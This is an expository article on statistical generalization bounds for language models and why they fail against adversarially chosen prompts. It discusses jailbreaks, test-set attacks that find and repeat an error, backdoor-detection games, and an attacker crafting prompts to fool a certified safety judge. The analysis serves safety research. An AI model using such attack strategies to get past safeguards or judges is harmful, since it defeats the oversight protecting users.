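# Statistical guarantees for language models when an adversary chooses the prompts

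## What a bound on average log loss promises

A generalization bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on a trained model's average error on data it has not seen. The limit depends on the model's error on its training data and on some measure of the model's complexity. For a long time, the limits for large neural networks were so high that they ruled out almost nothing, because these networks are flexible enough to fit almost any data. The first useful limits for language models are only a few years old.

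All of these theorems assume that new data are drawn at random. People who attack language models instead search for prompts on which a model misbehaves, and one such prompt may be enough. Anyone basing a safety claim on a statistical guarantee therefore needs to know how much of it still holds when an adversary chooses the prompts. That depends on what the guarantee covers when there is no adversary.

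### Prompts, responses and log loss

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible response. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 tokens. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Sampling tokens one at a time from these probabilities produces the text that a user reads.

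Log loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, a token assigned probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one assigned probability 1/1024 has a loss of 10 bits. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The loss of a response is the sum of the losses of its tokens.

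No model can bring its average log loss to zero on real text, because real text is partly unpredictable. Call whatever produces the text the source, and suppose it has its own probabilities P for the responses to each prompt. A model that matched P exactly would still pay an average loss equal to the source's entropy, the randomness that nobody can predict away. What an actual model Q pays on top of that is its excess log loss. For one prompt, the excess equals a standard quantity called the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) from source to model:

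KL(P‖Q) = the average of ln(P(response) / Q(response)), over responses drawn from P

The KL divergence between the source and the model is zero only when their probabilities agree. It grows without limit as the model's probability for something the source produces approaches zero.

Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt chosen to make such a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to a request to make the model comply. Neither is a random draw from ordinary text, and the theorems below cover only prompts drawn from the same distribution as their sample.

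### The compression bound

The usual guarantee is a PAC bound, for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1−δ over the random training sample, the average loss on new draws from the same distribution is below a stated number. PAC-Bayes bounds are a family of these in which a model pays for its complexity according to a probability distribution over models that the analyst fixes before seeing the sample. In the form that has worked for language models, the payment depends on how far the trained model can be compressed:

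average loss ≤ training loss + Δ · √( (L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The left side is the log loss per token averaged over all the documents that the source might produce, which nobody can measure directly. The training loss is the same average over the n documents in the sample. Those documents must be i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is drawn separately from one fixed distribution. L is the description length, the number of bits needed to write down the trained model in a code fixed in advance, and the factor ln 2 converts those bits to nats. δ is the tolerated chance that the sample is unrepresentative enough to make the inequality false; 5% is a common choice. Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest loss that one document can produce.

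For a single model fixed in advance, the bound would not need L. Hoeffding's inequality shows that an average over many independent documents is rarely far from its expected value. But training picks the model after looking at the sample, out of an astronomical number of candidates, and some of those candidates will fit the sample by luck. The proof deals with this by dividing the tolerated failure chance δ among all the candidates, giving a model with description length L the share 2^(−L)·δ. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1−δ the inequality holds for every candidate at once, including the one training picks. A model with a longer description gets a smaller share, so its bound has to allow a wider gap between the sample average and the expected value. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) gives the general PAC-Bayes theorem, which covers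 a distribution over models chosen after training and replaces L · ln 2 with the KL divergence from that distribution to the one fixed beforehand.

Log loss does not fit this formula as it stands, since it has no maximum. A model that gives some token a probability of one in 10³⁰ pays 100 bits when the token turns up, and a probability of zero costs infinitely much. A rare document of that kind could ruin the true average without ever appearing in the sample, so no finite sample could exclude it. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore cap the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. With vocabulary size V and a mixing weight α, each token's probability becomes

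(1−α) · (the model's probability) + α/V

No token can now have a probability below α/V, so no loss exceeds log₂(V/α), and the range is Δ = log₂(1 + (1−α)V/α). With V around 50,000 and α = 1/6, Δ is about 18 bits. The mixture can raise the loss on each token by up to 0.26 bits, and about one in six tokens sampled from it would be random noise. A smaller α reduces both effects but widens Δ, so the researchers search for the value that gives the best bound.

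For a model with a description length L of 1 million bits, a sample of n = 100 million documents, and a loss range of 18 bits per token, L · ln 2 is about 693,000. At δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) adds only about 3. Dividing the sum by 2n, or 200 million, gives 0.0035. The square root of that is 0.059, and multiplying by 18 gives a gap of about 1.1 bits per token. If the capped model's training loss were 4 bits per token, its average loss on new documents would be at most 5.1, with 95% confidence.

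The gap depends on the square root of L/n, so halving it takes four times as many documents or a description a quarter as long. A million bits is only about 125 kilobytes. The smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-2 family has 124 million parameters, or about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. For a description that long, the same formula gives a gap of 47 bits per token, while guessing uniformly over the vocabulary has a log loss of only 15.6 bits per token. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees no more than what is true without any learning, like an error rate of at most 100%.

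### What researchers have certified

Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models by training models that were compressible from the start. They started from randomly initialized GPT-2 architectures and trained only a small set of numbers, tens of thousands in many of the runs. A fixed random projection maps these numbers to changes in the network's weights. After training, they rounded the numbers to a few levels and encoded them compactly. For the 124-million-parameter architecture, the resulting bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing.

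This was more a proof of principle than a usable certificate. The compressed model's output was often ungrammatical, and its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture with ordinary training. The bound for the ordinary model, which is the one people would want to use, was 70.76.

Much of the trouble came from the small sample size, because a training set holds far fewer documents than tokens. In a second paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted every token as an example. Tokens within a document are not independent, so they replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each term to depend on earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound stayed nonvacuous even for model descriptions of billions of bits, so it covered ordinary pretrained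 models rounded to 2 bits per weight.

| Model | Parameters | Unit of the sample | Certified loss (bits per token) | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 architecture, ordinary training | 124 million | document | 70.76 (vacuous) | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 architecture, compressed training | 124 million | document | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 architecture, compressed training | 849 million | document | 12.01 | 15.62 |
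| GPT-2, rounded after training | 124 million | token | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 2-bit weights | 7 billion | token | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 2-bit weights | 13 billion | token | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2, 2-bit weights | 70 billion | token | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The arithmetic of the worked case also applies to the LLaMA2 rows. Seven billion weights at 2 bits each take 14 billion bits to describe, or about one bit for every hundred tokens. That is the same ratio as a million bits to 100 million documents, so the gap should again be a little over 1 bit. The 70-billion-weight model has a description ten times as long for the same text, so its gap should be about three times as wide. This is why its bound is worse, even though larger models in this family generally predict better.

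A document-level bound covers new documents from the same distribution, including their openings. The token-level theorem of Lotfi and colleagues instead covers only the contexts that occurred in the training text, where a context is the words that precede a given token. For each context, it takes the expected loss if the source wrote the next token again, and it then averages these losses. (The training data of the LLaMA2 models is unknown, so for them a public text collection replaces the training text.) Lotfi and colleagues state explicitly that the guarantee does not extend to other contexts, so it does not cover a new prompt, even one that an ordinary user typed with no ill intent.

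The researchers argue that their quantity is still informative because next tokens are hard to predict even after a familiar context, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model could not score well by reciting the one continuation it saw. They also estimated the quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes, using LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the real source, and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is decent evidence that the quantity tracks general ability, but it comes from only four model sizes and benign benchmarks. A correlation across models also does not bound any one model's loss on a new prompt.

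The chat versions of LLaMA2 had looser bounds than the base versions because training for dialogue made them worse at predicting ordinary text. This matters for safety because jailbreaks usually target chat models, which here have the weaker bounds.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the bound by replacing Azuma's inequality with one that accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. The leading term of the gap then shrinks in proportion to L/n rather than to its square root. In a typical case they work through, with 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, the gap is about 1.8 nats (2.6 bits) per token, on top of a training loss of around 2 nats. They tested the theory on the Pythia models, an open family whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. Their bound also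 averages only over training contexts.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, point out that the bounds in the table apply to the compressed or rounded network, and that nothing in the theory ties its behavior to that of the original. Their method certifies unaltered image classifiers with up to 600 million parameters, in one case with an error bound of 0.3 for a network whose measured error was 0.2. Bazinet and colleagues certify the original model indirectly, by certifying a simpler surrogate and then measuring how often the two disagree on fresh unlabeled examples. They applied this method to GPT-2 as a classifier of product reviews, which is much easier to certify than open-ended text generation.

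Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, bound the log loss of an unaltered model. They freeze the network and measure complexity by the number of internal features it uses. They tested the bound on GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma-2B and found that it can fall below the loss from uniform guessing with as few as about 50,000 text sequences in the sample. They correctly acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound, because L drops out of the formula once the model is fixed and the test documents are new. With 10,000 fresh documents and a range of 18 bits, the gap between the measured average loss and the Hoeffding bound is 0.22 bits per token. An ordinary test set therefore gives a better certificate, but compression bounds add an explanation of why training generalizes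 and a way to certify a model without setting data aside.

The same method works for losses other than log loss. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound task accuracy after reinforcement learning in which a checker rewards correct answers. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a public model with 4 billion parameters. The base model existed before the sample, so only the description of the update counts toward L, and they compressed it severely. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They state that the guarantee applies only when deployment prompts follow the training distribution. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify models that judge whether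 other models' outputs are safe, under the same i.i.d. assumption.

### From average loss to one behavior

Safety claims usually concern some set B of responses that a model should not give, such as instructions for making a weapon, rather than average prediction. Finzi and colleagues note that the quality of what a model generates may matter more than its log loss on natural text. But low log loss still constrains behavior, as a short inequality shows.

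Suppose that at some prompt the source never gives a response in B, and that the model gives one with total probability q. The model then has only 1−q left to divide among all the responses that the source does give. The best it can do is to divide that remainder in the source's own proportions. Each of those responses then gets 1−q times its true probability, and each costs −ln(1−q) nats more than it would under a perfect model. Any other division costs more on average. Hence

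excess log loss ≥ −ln(1−q) ≥ q

The model's probability of B at a prompt is at most its excess log loss there, in nats. The same holds for averages over prompts, so a model with an average excess of 0.01 nats gives responses in B at most 1% of the time on average. The inequality covers everything the source never produces, so nobody has to list the contents of B.

The condition on the source is strong. It may hold for demonstrations that people wrote and vetted, but it is much less plausible for text collected from the open web. The limit also applies only to the average over prompts. A model satisfies the 1% limit exactly if it always gives a response in B on some set of prompts that makes up 1% of cases, and never does on any other prompt.

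The excess in the inequality is for a whole response, while the published bounds are per token. A total excess of 0.01 nats over a 200-token response averages 0.00005 nats per token. The gap of 1.1 bits (about 0.76 nats) in the worked case is about 15,000 times that.

Every bound above limits the total log loss, which is the source's entropy plus the excess, and only the excess gives information about B. Limiting the excess requires a lower limit on the entropy, but nobody knows the entropy of human text. Measuring the loss of better models doesn't provide a lower limit, because each measurement shows only that the entropy is no higher than that loss. Researchers fit curves to the losses of models of increasing size and read off the level at which the curve would flatten. Finzi and colleagues use such a fit, in which a constant represents the unpredictable part of the text. The fit gives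 an estimate of the entropy that is useful for planning a training run but is not a guaranteed lower limit.

Without such a limit, the cautious choice is to count the entire certified loss as excess. Let B be the set of tokens that the source would never write next at a given point. The best figure in the table, 4.28 bits per token for LLaMA2-7B, allows the model to pick a token from B up to 95% of the time on average. Even if we generously assume that the training loss exactly equals the entropy, so that only the 1.1-bit gap from the worked case counts as excess, the model could still pick from B up to about 52% of the time.

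## Where the proof needs randomly drawn prompts

Even if researchers overcame these numerical problems and certified that a model gives responses in B at most 1% of the time on average, the certificate would not cover a jailbreak, because the proof relies on random sampling in two places. One of them is easy to miss because it involves no algebra.

### The simplest proof

The bound applies to a list of M models, chosen before anyone sees the sample, and a loss that always lies between 0 and Δ. For each model, it limits how far the true average loss over the distribution, R, can exceed the average loss on the n sampled examples, r. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts by proving it for a single model on the list.

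Every example comes from the distribution that defines R, so each loss has expected value R, and r is correct on average. It could still be far too low in an unlucky sample. To limit the chance of this, the proof looks at e^(tn(R−r)), where t is a positive number. This quantity becomes enormous when r falls well below R. Because the examples are independent, its expected value splits into a product of n factors, one per example, and Hoeffding's inequality limits each factor to e^(t²Δ²/8). By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative seldom exceeds its expected value by a large multiple, so r is seldom far below R. With the best choice of t, this gives

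probability that R − r > s ≤ e^(−2ns²/Δ²)

If all n examples were copies of one document, r would be no more reliable than a single measurement. Lotfi and colleagues therefore treated a whole document as one example in their main results.

The second half of the proof is the union bound, which divides δ among the candidates as the compression bound did. Here each of the M models gets an equal share, δ/M, so with probability at least 1−δ every model on the list satisfies

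R ≤ r + Δ · √( ln(M/δ) / 2n )

Picking one model out of M takes log₂ M bits, so ln M takes the place of L · ln 2 in the compression bound. Choosing among many models widens the gap modestly. For an error rate (Δ = 1), 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the gap is 1.2 percentage points for one model fixed in advance and 2.9 points for the best of a million.

The union bound needs no assumption about sampling, but applying the result also requires random sampling. R is an average over the distribution, so it describes a prompt in deployment only if that prompt is a new draw from the same distribution. People who issue a certificate can make the training examples independent by drawing them at random from a larger collection, but they cannot control what users will type.

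The union bound lets training pick any of the M models after seeing the sample, because each model has a measured loss on all n examples. The same argument does not extend to an attacker who picks any prompt after seeing the model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them have no measured loss from which a second union bound could start.

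### The order of moves

The theorem describes a sequence of four moves:

1. The world supplies a distribution of prompts, which then stays the same.
2. Developers draw a random sample from it.
3. Training uses the sample to pick a model.
4. Someone sends the model a prompt.

The guarantee covers the fourth move only if the prompt is another random draw, made without regard to how the third move turned out.

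The chance of failure can depend heavily on whether the adversary chooses a prompt before or after training. In an artificial example, there are a million equally likely prompts, and training always leaves the model failing on exactly one of them, chosen at random. An adversary who must choose a prompt before training has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, while one who can examine the trained model and find the failing prompt is certain to cause one. The model's average failure rate is the same in both cases. A high probability of safety on each prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that any training run will produce a model that is safe on every prompt.

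Lamb and colleagues state this condition explicitly for their certified safety judges. The certificates cover prompt–response pairs from a fixed deployed generator, the model whose outputs the judge checks. An attacker who learns how the judge decides could write prompts that lead the generator to produce pairs the judge gets wrong. The pairs would then no longer follow the certified distribution, even though the generator and the judge are unchanged.

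A statistical bound can be valid even when jailbreaks are unavoidable. *Mission Impossible* (2024) derives both results in one framework, which separates the harmful concept in a prompt from the rest of the prompt and assumes that jailbreaks keep the concept and vary the rest. It gives a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for pretraining. Under further assumptions, it shows that safety training cannot rule out jailbreaks, because the trained model does not put enough probability on safe responses.

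### One error, repeated

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, point out that an attacker who finds a single input that a classifier gets wrong can submit it repeatedly. The error rate on the submitted inputs is then 100%, even if the certified average error rate was one in a billion. This holds even under realizability, the assumption that the true rule is among the hypotheses the learner considers.

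They also staged the attack. They trained a classifier on handwritten lowercase letters, found letters that it misread, and repeated those many times in the test set. Earlier methods that let a classifier decline doubtful inputs don't help here, because they settle what to decline without looking at the incoming inputs as a group. (Their own algorithm, which also abstains, does look at them.)

Finding the first error need not take any skill. Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, worked out what happens when the attacker then repeats the mistake. A classifier with error rate r makes its first error after 1/r attempts on average, so over m attempts the error rate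 is roughly

(m − 1/r) / m

If a classifier of small photographs has a 2% error rate on randomly drawn photographs, an attacker needs about 50 attempts to find a mistake. An attacker with 10,000 attempts can repeat that mistake for the rest of them, which raises the error rate to about 99.5%. Keeping that figure to 5% would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 on randomly drawn photographs, and a longer deployment would require an even lower rate.

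Language models usually sample their responses at random, so a prompt that works once may fail the next time. Goodfellow also considers randomized classifiers and finds that the attacker's success rate approaches the failure rate of the worst input found so far. Even a low rate can be enough for a jailbreak. If a prompt draws out a forbidden response 1% of the time, 100 independent tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

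A very low error rate slows the test set attack, but a better search method may not need many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work on one synthetic, high-dimensional dataset, where an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose error rate was below one in 100 million. Rare errors are therefore not always hard to find, though nobody has shown that the result holds as tightly for natural images.

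### Two models with the same average

The repetition argument starts from an error that the attacker has found. A second construction shows why no realistic sample could have ruled that error out. Suppose models A and B give identical probabilities on every prompt but one, which has probability 10⁻³⁰ under the certified distribution. On that prompt, A refuses and B gives the forbidden response. With a loss range of 18 bits per token, their average losses differ by less than 10⁻²⁸ bits. A sample of a trillion prompts would include that prompt with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸, so both models almost certainly have the same training loss.

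The complexity term is also nearly the same for A and B. B may need a longer description because it has to store the exception, but in the worked case with a million-bit model and a gap of 1.1 bits per token, 10,000 extra bits would raise the bound by only about 0.005.

A probability of 10⁻³⁰ is typical for a specific piece of text. At 4 bits per token, a particular 25-token prompt has about that probability, and most longer prompts are far less likely. There could also be many exceptions. If B misbehaved on 10²⁰ prompts of this kind, together they would make up about one in ten billion randomly drawn prompts.

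*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game with a similar pair of models. An attacker chooses a distribution and an original function. A trigger is then drawn at random from the distribution, and the attacker builds a second function that differs from the original on the trigger but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must tell which case it is in.

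With unlimited computing power, the defender can do well when ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The defender labels small random samples with the suspect function, learns from them what the label of the given input should be, and compares this with the label the function actually gives. To make the result reliable, the defender repeats the procedure and takes a majority vote. The samples almost never contain an input on which the suspect function and the original disagree, so the prediction follows the original.

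Two limits keep this result from being a defense against jailbreaks. First, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender exists for the class of all functions that circuits of reasonable size can compute. Second, the result requires a random trigger. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. A person writing a jailbreak chooses the prompt, though someone else built the model.

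### Three degrees of selection

Prompts can depart from random draws to different extents, and the remedy depends on which assumption has failed.

People who have no wish to make a chatbot fail may still write to it in ways that rarely appear in its training text. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which could miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19. The training and deployment distributions now differ, but the patients did not choose their scans by studying the classifier, so the theorem can apply again if we draw a fresh random sample from the new population.

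**People who pick prompts by hand.** Gilmer and colleagues collected examples of people fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that detects hot dogs in photos. The successful examples included photos of a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume, and the people who took them presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning. Someone who picks prompts this way departs from the certified distribution and chooses prompts based on how the model behaves. Retraining the model then changes which prompts people pick, so a fresh sample may be out of date as soon as developers train on it.

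An adaptive attacker uses each response to decide what to try next, often with software that tests many candidates. The prompts then depend on the model and on one another, so they are neither independent nor identically distributed. Goodfellow argues that research on adversarial examples had focused too much on changes in distribution. A typical experiment starts from a randomly drawn image, looks for the most damaging small alteration, and averages the results over many starting images. That average understates how well an attacker can do by choosing the starting image.

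The test set attack is difficult for any defense that looks for strange inputs, because every candidate prompt comes from the certified distribution. The choice of the final prompt is biased because the attacker kept one that had worked.

How far an attacker can search depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. In Goodfellow's examples, a person who keeps returning in different glasses to a guarded entrance with face recognition risks arrest, while anyone can probe a detector of fake images from anonymous accounts. An attacker who can buy a copy of the system can do all the testing offline. Attackers can do the same with language models whose weights are public, such as the LLaMA2 models in the table of certified losses.

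Researchers disagree about how much total error matters for security. Gilmer and colleagues write that more errors should only make a classifier easier to attack. Goodfellow, a coauthor, dissents in the same paper, arguing that attackers care more about whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. If he is right, average error is a poor measure of security even for comparing two models, because it doesn't measure any of these properties.

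### When an average is enough

Average performance is a reasonable standard when individual failures do little harm and developers can correct them. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, makes this precise in *Low-stakes alignment*. Let ρ be the largest loss that any one decision can cause, k the number of decisions an AI system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total loss to exceed that of a system that always acts as intended by at most a constant multiple of ρ · k · √T.

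With ρ = 1, k = 100 and T = 100 million, the limit ρ · k · √T is a million, or 0.01 per decision. The inputs are allowed to change along the way because retraining lets the system adapt. Christiano can cite a proof of this kind of limit only for convex loss functions, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. For neural networks, he relies on heuristic arguments and on experiments that seem consistent with them.

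If one response can cause irreversible harm, ρ is as large as everything at stake, so the limit allows a total loss, and retraining comes too late to help. Christiano therefore treats catastrophes as a separate part of the problem, which good average performance does not solve. An attacker may make the failure rate irrelevant, but even without one, a service that answers a billion prompts a day with a failure rate of one in a billion fails about once a day.

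ARC is trying to estimate a model's probability of catastrophic failure from its internal structure, without waiting for a failure to appear in a sample. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably small, according to one ARC researcher's description of the plan. ARC has so far found an efficient way to estimate the average output of simple networks with typical random weights, and several parts of the plan remain undeveloped. If the plan succeeded, the proof would no longer rely on sampled behavior. But the estimate would still be an average over some distribution of inputs, so an exact answer for model B would be 10⁻³⁰ unless that distribution included the attacker's choices.

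The obvious alternative is to require good behavior on every possible prompt. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) argues that people often conflate several distinct reasons for making worst-case assumptions. One reason is that somebody is optimizing against you. Even if only a tiny share of the options are bad, the opponent is looking for exactly those. The share matters more when a random process picks the option. Ordinary training, for example, is not a search for dangerous models, so the risk depends on how common they are among the models it might produce.

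This distinction fits the order of moves well. Training is a search for low loss, and probability is suitable for describing what it finds. A jailbreaker searches for failures, so the defender must show that bad prompts don't exist or are too hard to find. Shlegeris also defends pessimistic assumptions as a research method. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a scheme that works under this assumption also works when nobody is listening.

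Some readers of the post replied that most worst-case assumptions in machine learning make a problem impossible. In a simple case from Goldwasser and colleagues, every training example is the same point. The data then don't determine the correct label anywhere else, so without further assumptions, no learner that must always answer can guarantee few errors on arbitrary inputs.

Other readers answered that this depends on the goal. Predicting correctly in the worst case may be hopeless, but never doing deliberate harm might not be. A model that refuses every request does no deliberate harm on any prompt, but it is useless. The reply is persuasive, but someone still has to define the harm precisely and show that no prompt produces it from a model that remains useful.

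## How much a bound weakens as prompts are selected

Real prompts often fall somewhere between random draws and a completely free choice. If we can limit how far they depart from the certified distribution (the one sampled to establish the guarantee), a weaker guarantee still holds, and we can calculate how much weaker it is.

### A cap on the density ratio

Let P now be the certified distribution of prompts, and let Q be the distribution of the prompts that somebody actually sends. The density ratio r(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is how many times likelier the prompt x is under Q than under P. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, start from an identity that links averages under the two distributions. For any loss f,

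average of f under Q = average of r · f under P

This holds as long as Q never produces a prompt that has probability zero under P. For each prompt, the right side contributes P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x)) · f(x), which is just Q(x) · f(x). If the ratio never exceeds some number C, and f is never negative, then putting C in place of r can only raise the right side. Hence

average of f under Q ≤ C · average of f under P

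Failure rates and excess log loss are never negative, so the inequality applies to both. If a model fails on at most one in a million prompts from P, and C is 1,000, it fails on at most one in a thousand prompts from Q. This step involves no sampling, so the inequality holds for every Q at once, including one that an attacker chooses after examining the model. Calculating the bound still requires knowing C.

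An attacker who always sends the same prompt x has a ratio of 1/P(x) there. If ε is the model's average excess log loss under P, then

excess log loss at x ≤ ε / P(x)

If ε is 0.01 nats, the excess is at most 0.1 nats for a prompt that makes up a tenth of the certified distribution. The probability of a forbidden response is at most the excess, so it is at most 10%. For a 25-token prompt with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the limit on the excess is 10²⁸ nats. This limit is vacuous, because guessing every token of a 200-token response uniformly gives a loss of only about 2,200 nats.

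No proof could improve this limit without further assumptions. If a model predicts perfectly on every prompt except x, then ε equals P(x) times the excess at x, so the excess at x equals the limit, ε/P(x).

### A cap on the KL divergence

A single rare prompt can make the largest ratio, C, very large. If a prompt has probability 10⁻³⁰ under P and an attacker sends it once in every billion messages, C is at least 10²¹. The KL divergence from Q to P, written KL(Q‖P), instead averages the logarithm of the ratio over the prompts that Q produces. The rare prompt adds less than a ten-millionth of a nat to this average.

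To turn a KL budget into a failure rate, let F be the set of prompts on which the model fails, with total probability p under P and q under Q. The divergence splits into three parts. One part measures how much total probability has moved between F and the other prompts. The other two measure how Q has rearranged the prompts inside F and outside it, and neither can be negative. Dropping them leaves

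KL(Q‖P) ≥ q · ln(q/p) + (1−q) · ln((1−q)/(1−p))

An attacker reaches equality by raising the total probability of F while keeping P's relative probabilities within F and outside it. Therefore, no tighter bound can be derived from p and the KL divergence alone.

With p = 10⁻⁶, a budget of 1 nat looks like mild selection but allows a failure rate of about 9.5%. The attacker makes failing prompts 95,000 times likelier, but the logarithm of 95,000 is only about 11.5, and it applies to just 9.5% of messages, so it uses about 1.09 nats. The remaining prompts become slightly less likely than before, which lowers the total by about 0.09 nats. A budget of 6.2 nats allows a failure rate of 50%, and at 13.8 nats, which is ln(1/p), the attacker can succeed every time.

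*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025), a paper on training models to cope with changed conditions, uses a simpler additive version, in which the failure rate rises by at most √(KL/2). Its lemma is easier to apply but much looser when failures are rare:

| KL budget (nats) | Allowed failure rate, p = 10⁻⁶ | Allowed failure rate, p = 10⁻⁹ | Additive version, either p |
|---|---|---|---|
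| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.08% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 22% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% | 71% |
| 6.2 | 50% | 33% | vacuous |
| 13.8 | 100% | 70% | vacuous |

Reducing the average failure rate on random prompts, p, by a factor of a thousand lowers the failure rate allowed by the KL limit at 1 nat only from 9.5% to 5.9%. Under a cap on the density ratio, the allowed rate would also fall by a factor of a thousand. The KL limit depends on the logarithm of p, so a developer who relies on it gains little by reducing p.

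### Total variation

A third measure of the gap between P and Q is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of prompts. It runs from 0 to 1, and directly from its definition,

q ≤ p + total variation

Once p is far below the distance, improving the model barely changes this limit. The distance also doesn't measure whether the shift does any damage. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, shows two shifts of equal total variation. One raises accuracy by moving probability out of the region where a classifier makes mistakes, while the other, which an attacker will choose, lowers accuracy by moving probability into that region.

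Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, define a quantity that connects total variation with the density ratio:

D_k = the sum over all prompts of max(Q(x) − k · P(x), 0)

D_k is the total probability by which Q exceeds k times P. For any k of at least 1, the failure rate under Q is at most k · p + D_k. Setting k = 1 gives the total variation limit. If the ratio of Q to P never exceeds k, D_k is zero and the bound reduces to the ratio limit, k · p.

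D₁ is useful for mixed traffic. Suppose that 99.9% of a service's prompts follow P and attackers write the other 0.1%. Then D₁ is at most 0.001 whatever the attackers send, so with p = 10⁻⁶ the overall failure rate is at most about 0.1%. For a service that answers a billion prompts a day, this bound allows about a million failures, nearly all of them in responses to attackers. It therefore helps in judging the risk to the average user, but not in judging what attackers can obtain.

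All these inequalities describe the worst Q at a given distance, so they can greatly overstate the harm from changes that nobody designed to cause failures. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives an example. Its method sets a threshold for whether a model should answer or decline, with the aim of keeping the risk of error at or below 10%. After calibration on a default prompt template, the risk was 7.8% with a formally worded template and 20.3% with one that included an instruction to reason step by step. Differently worded templates produce no complete prompts in common, so the total variation is 1, the density ratio is infinite, and the inequalities allow an error rate of 100% in both cases.

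A bound can weaken less when the shift is measured closer to the outcome. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which also studies models that may decline to answer, compares only how often wrong answers fall on the accepting side of a threshold. The resulting distance is never larger than the distance between the distributions of the problems themselves, and may be much smaller.

Shifts in the prompts can do harm even without an attacker. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that a fixed threshold missed its risk target on 14 of 16 transfers between datasets.

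### Choosing among random prompts

For the test set attack, the amount of selection is easy to calculate. If the attacker tries N random prompts from P and keeps one that makes the model fail, the chance of success is

1 − (1−p)^N ≤ N · p

With p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 10⁶, this is about 63%. The density ratio C is at most N, because the attacker can only end up with x if x was among the N draws, which has a probability of at most N · P(x).

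The KL divergence takes a little more work. Imagine ranking all prompts by how close they bring the model to failure, and giving each random draw a number U between 0 and 1 according to its rank. If no single prompt is common enough to cause ties, these numbers are spread evenly. The largest of N such numbers has density N · U^(N−1), and the average logarithm of that density, over the largest number, is

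ln N − (N−1)/N

For a million prompts, that is 12.8 nats.

Researchers had used this formula for years as the exact divergence produced by best-of-n sampling, in which a program generates n responses and keeps the one that a reward function scores highest. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives only an upper limit. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely responses, so the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n rises. The same mathematics applies to selecting prompts.

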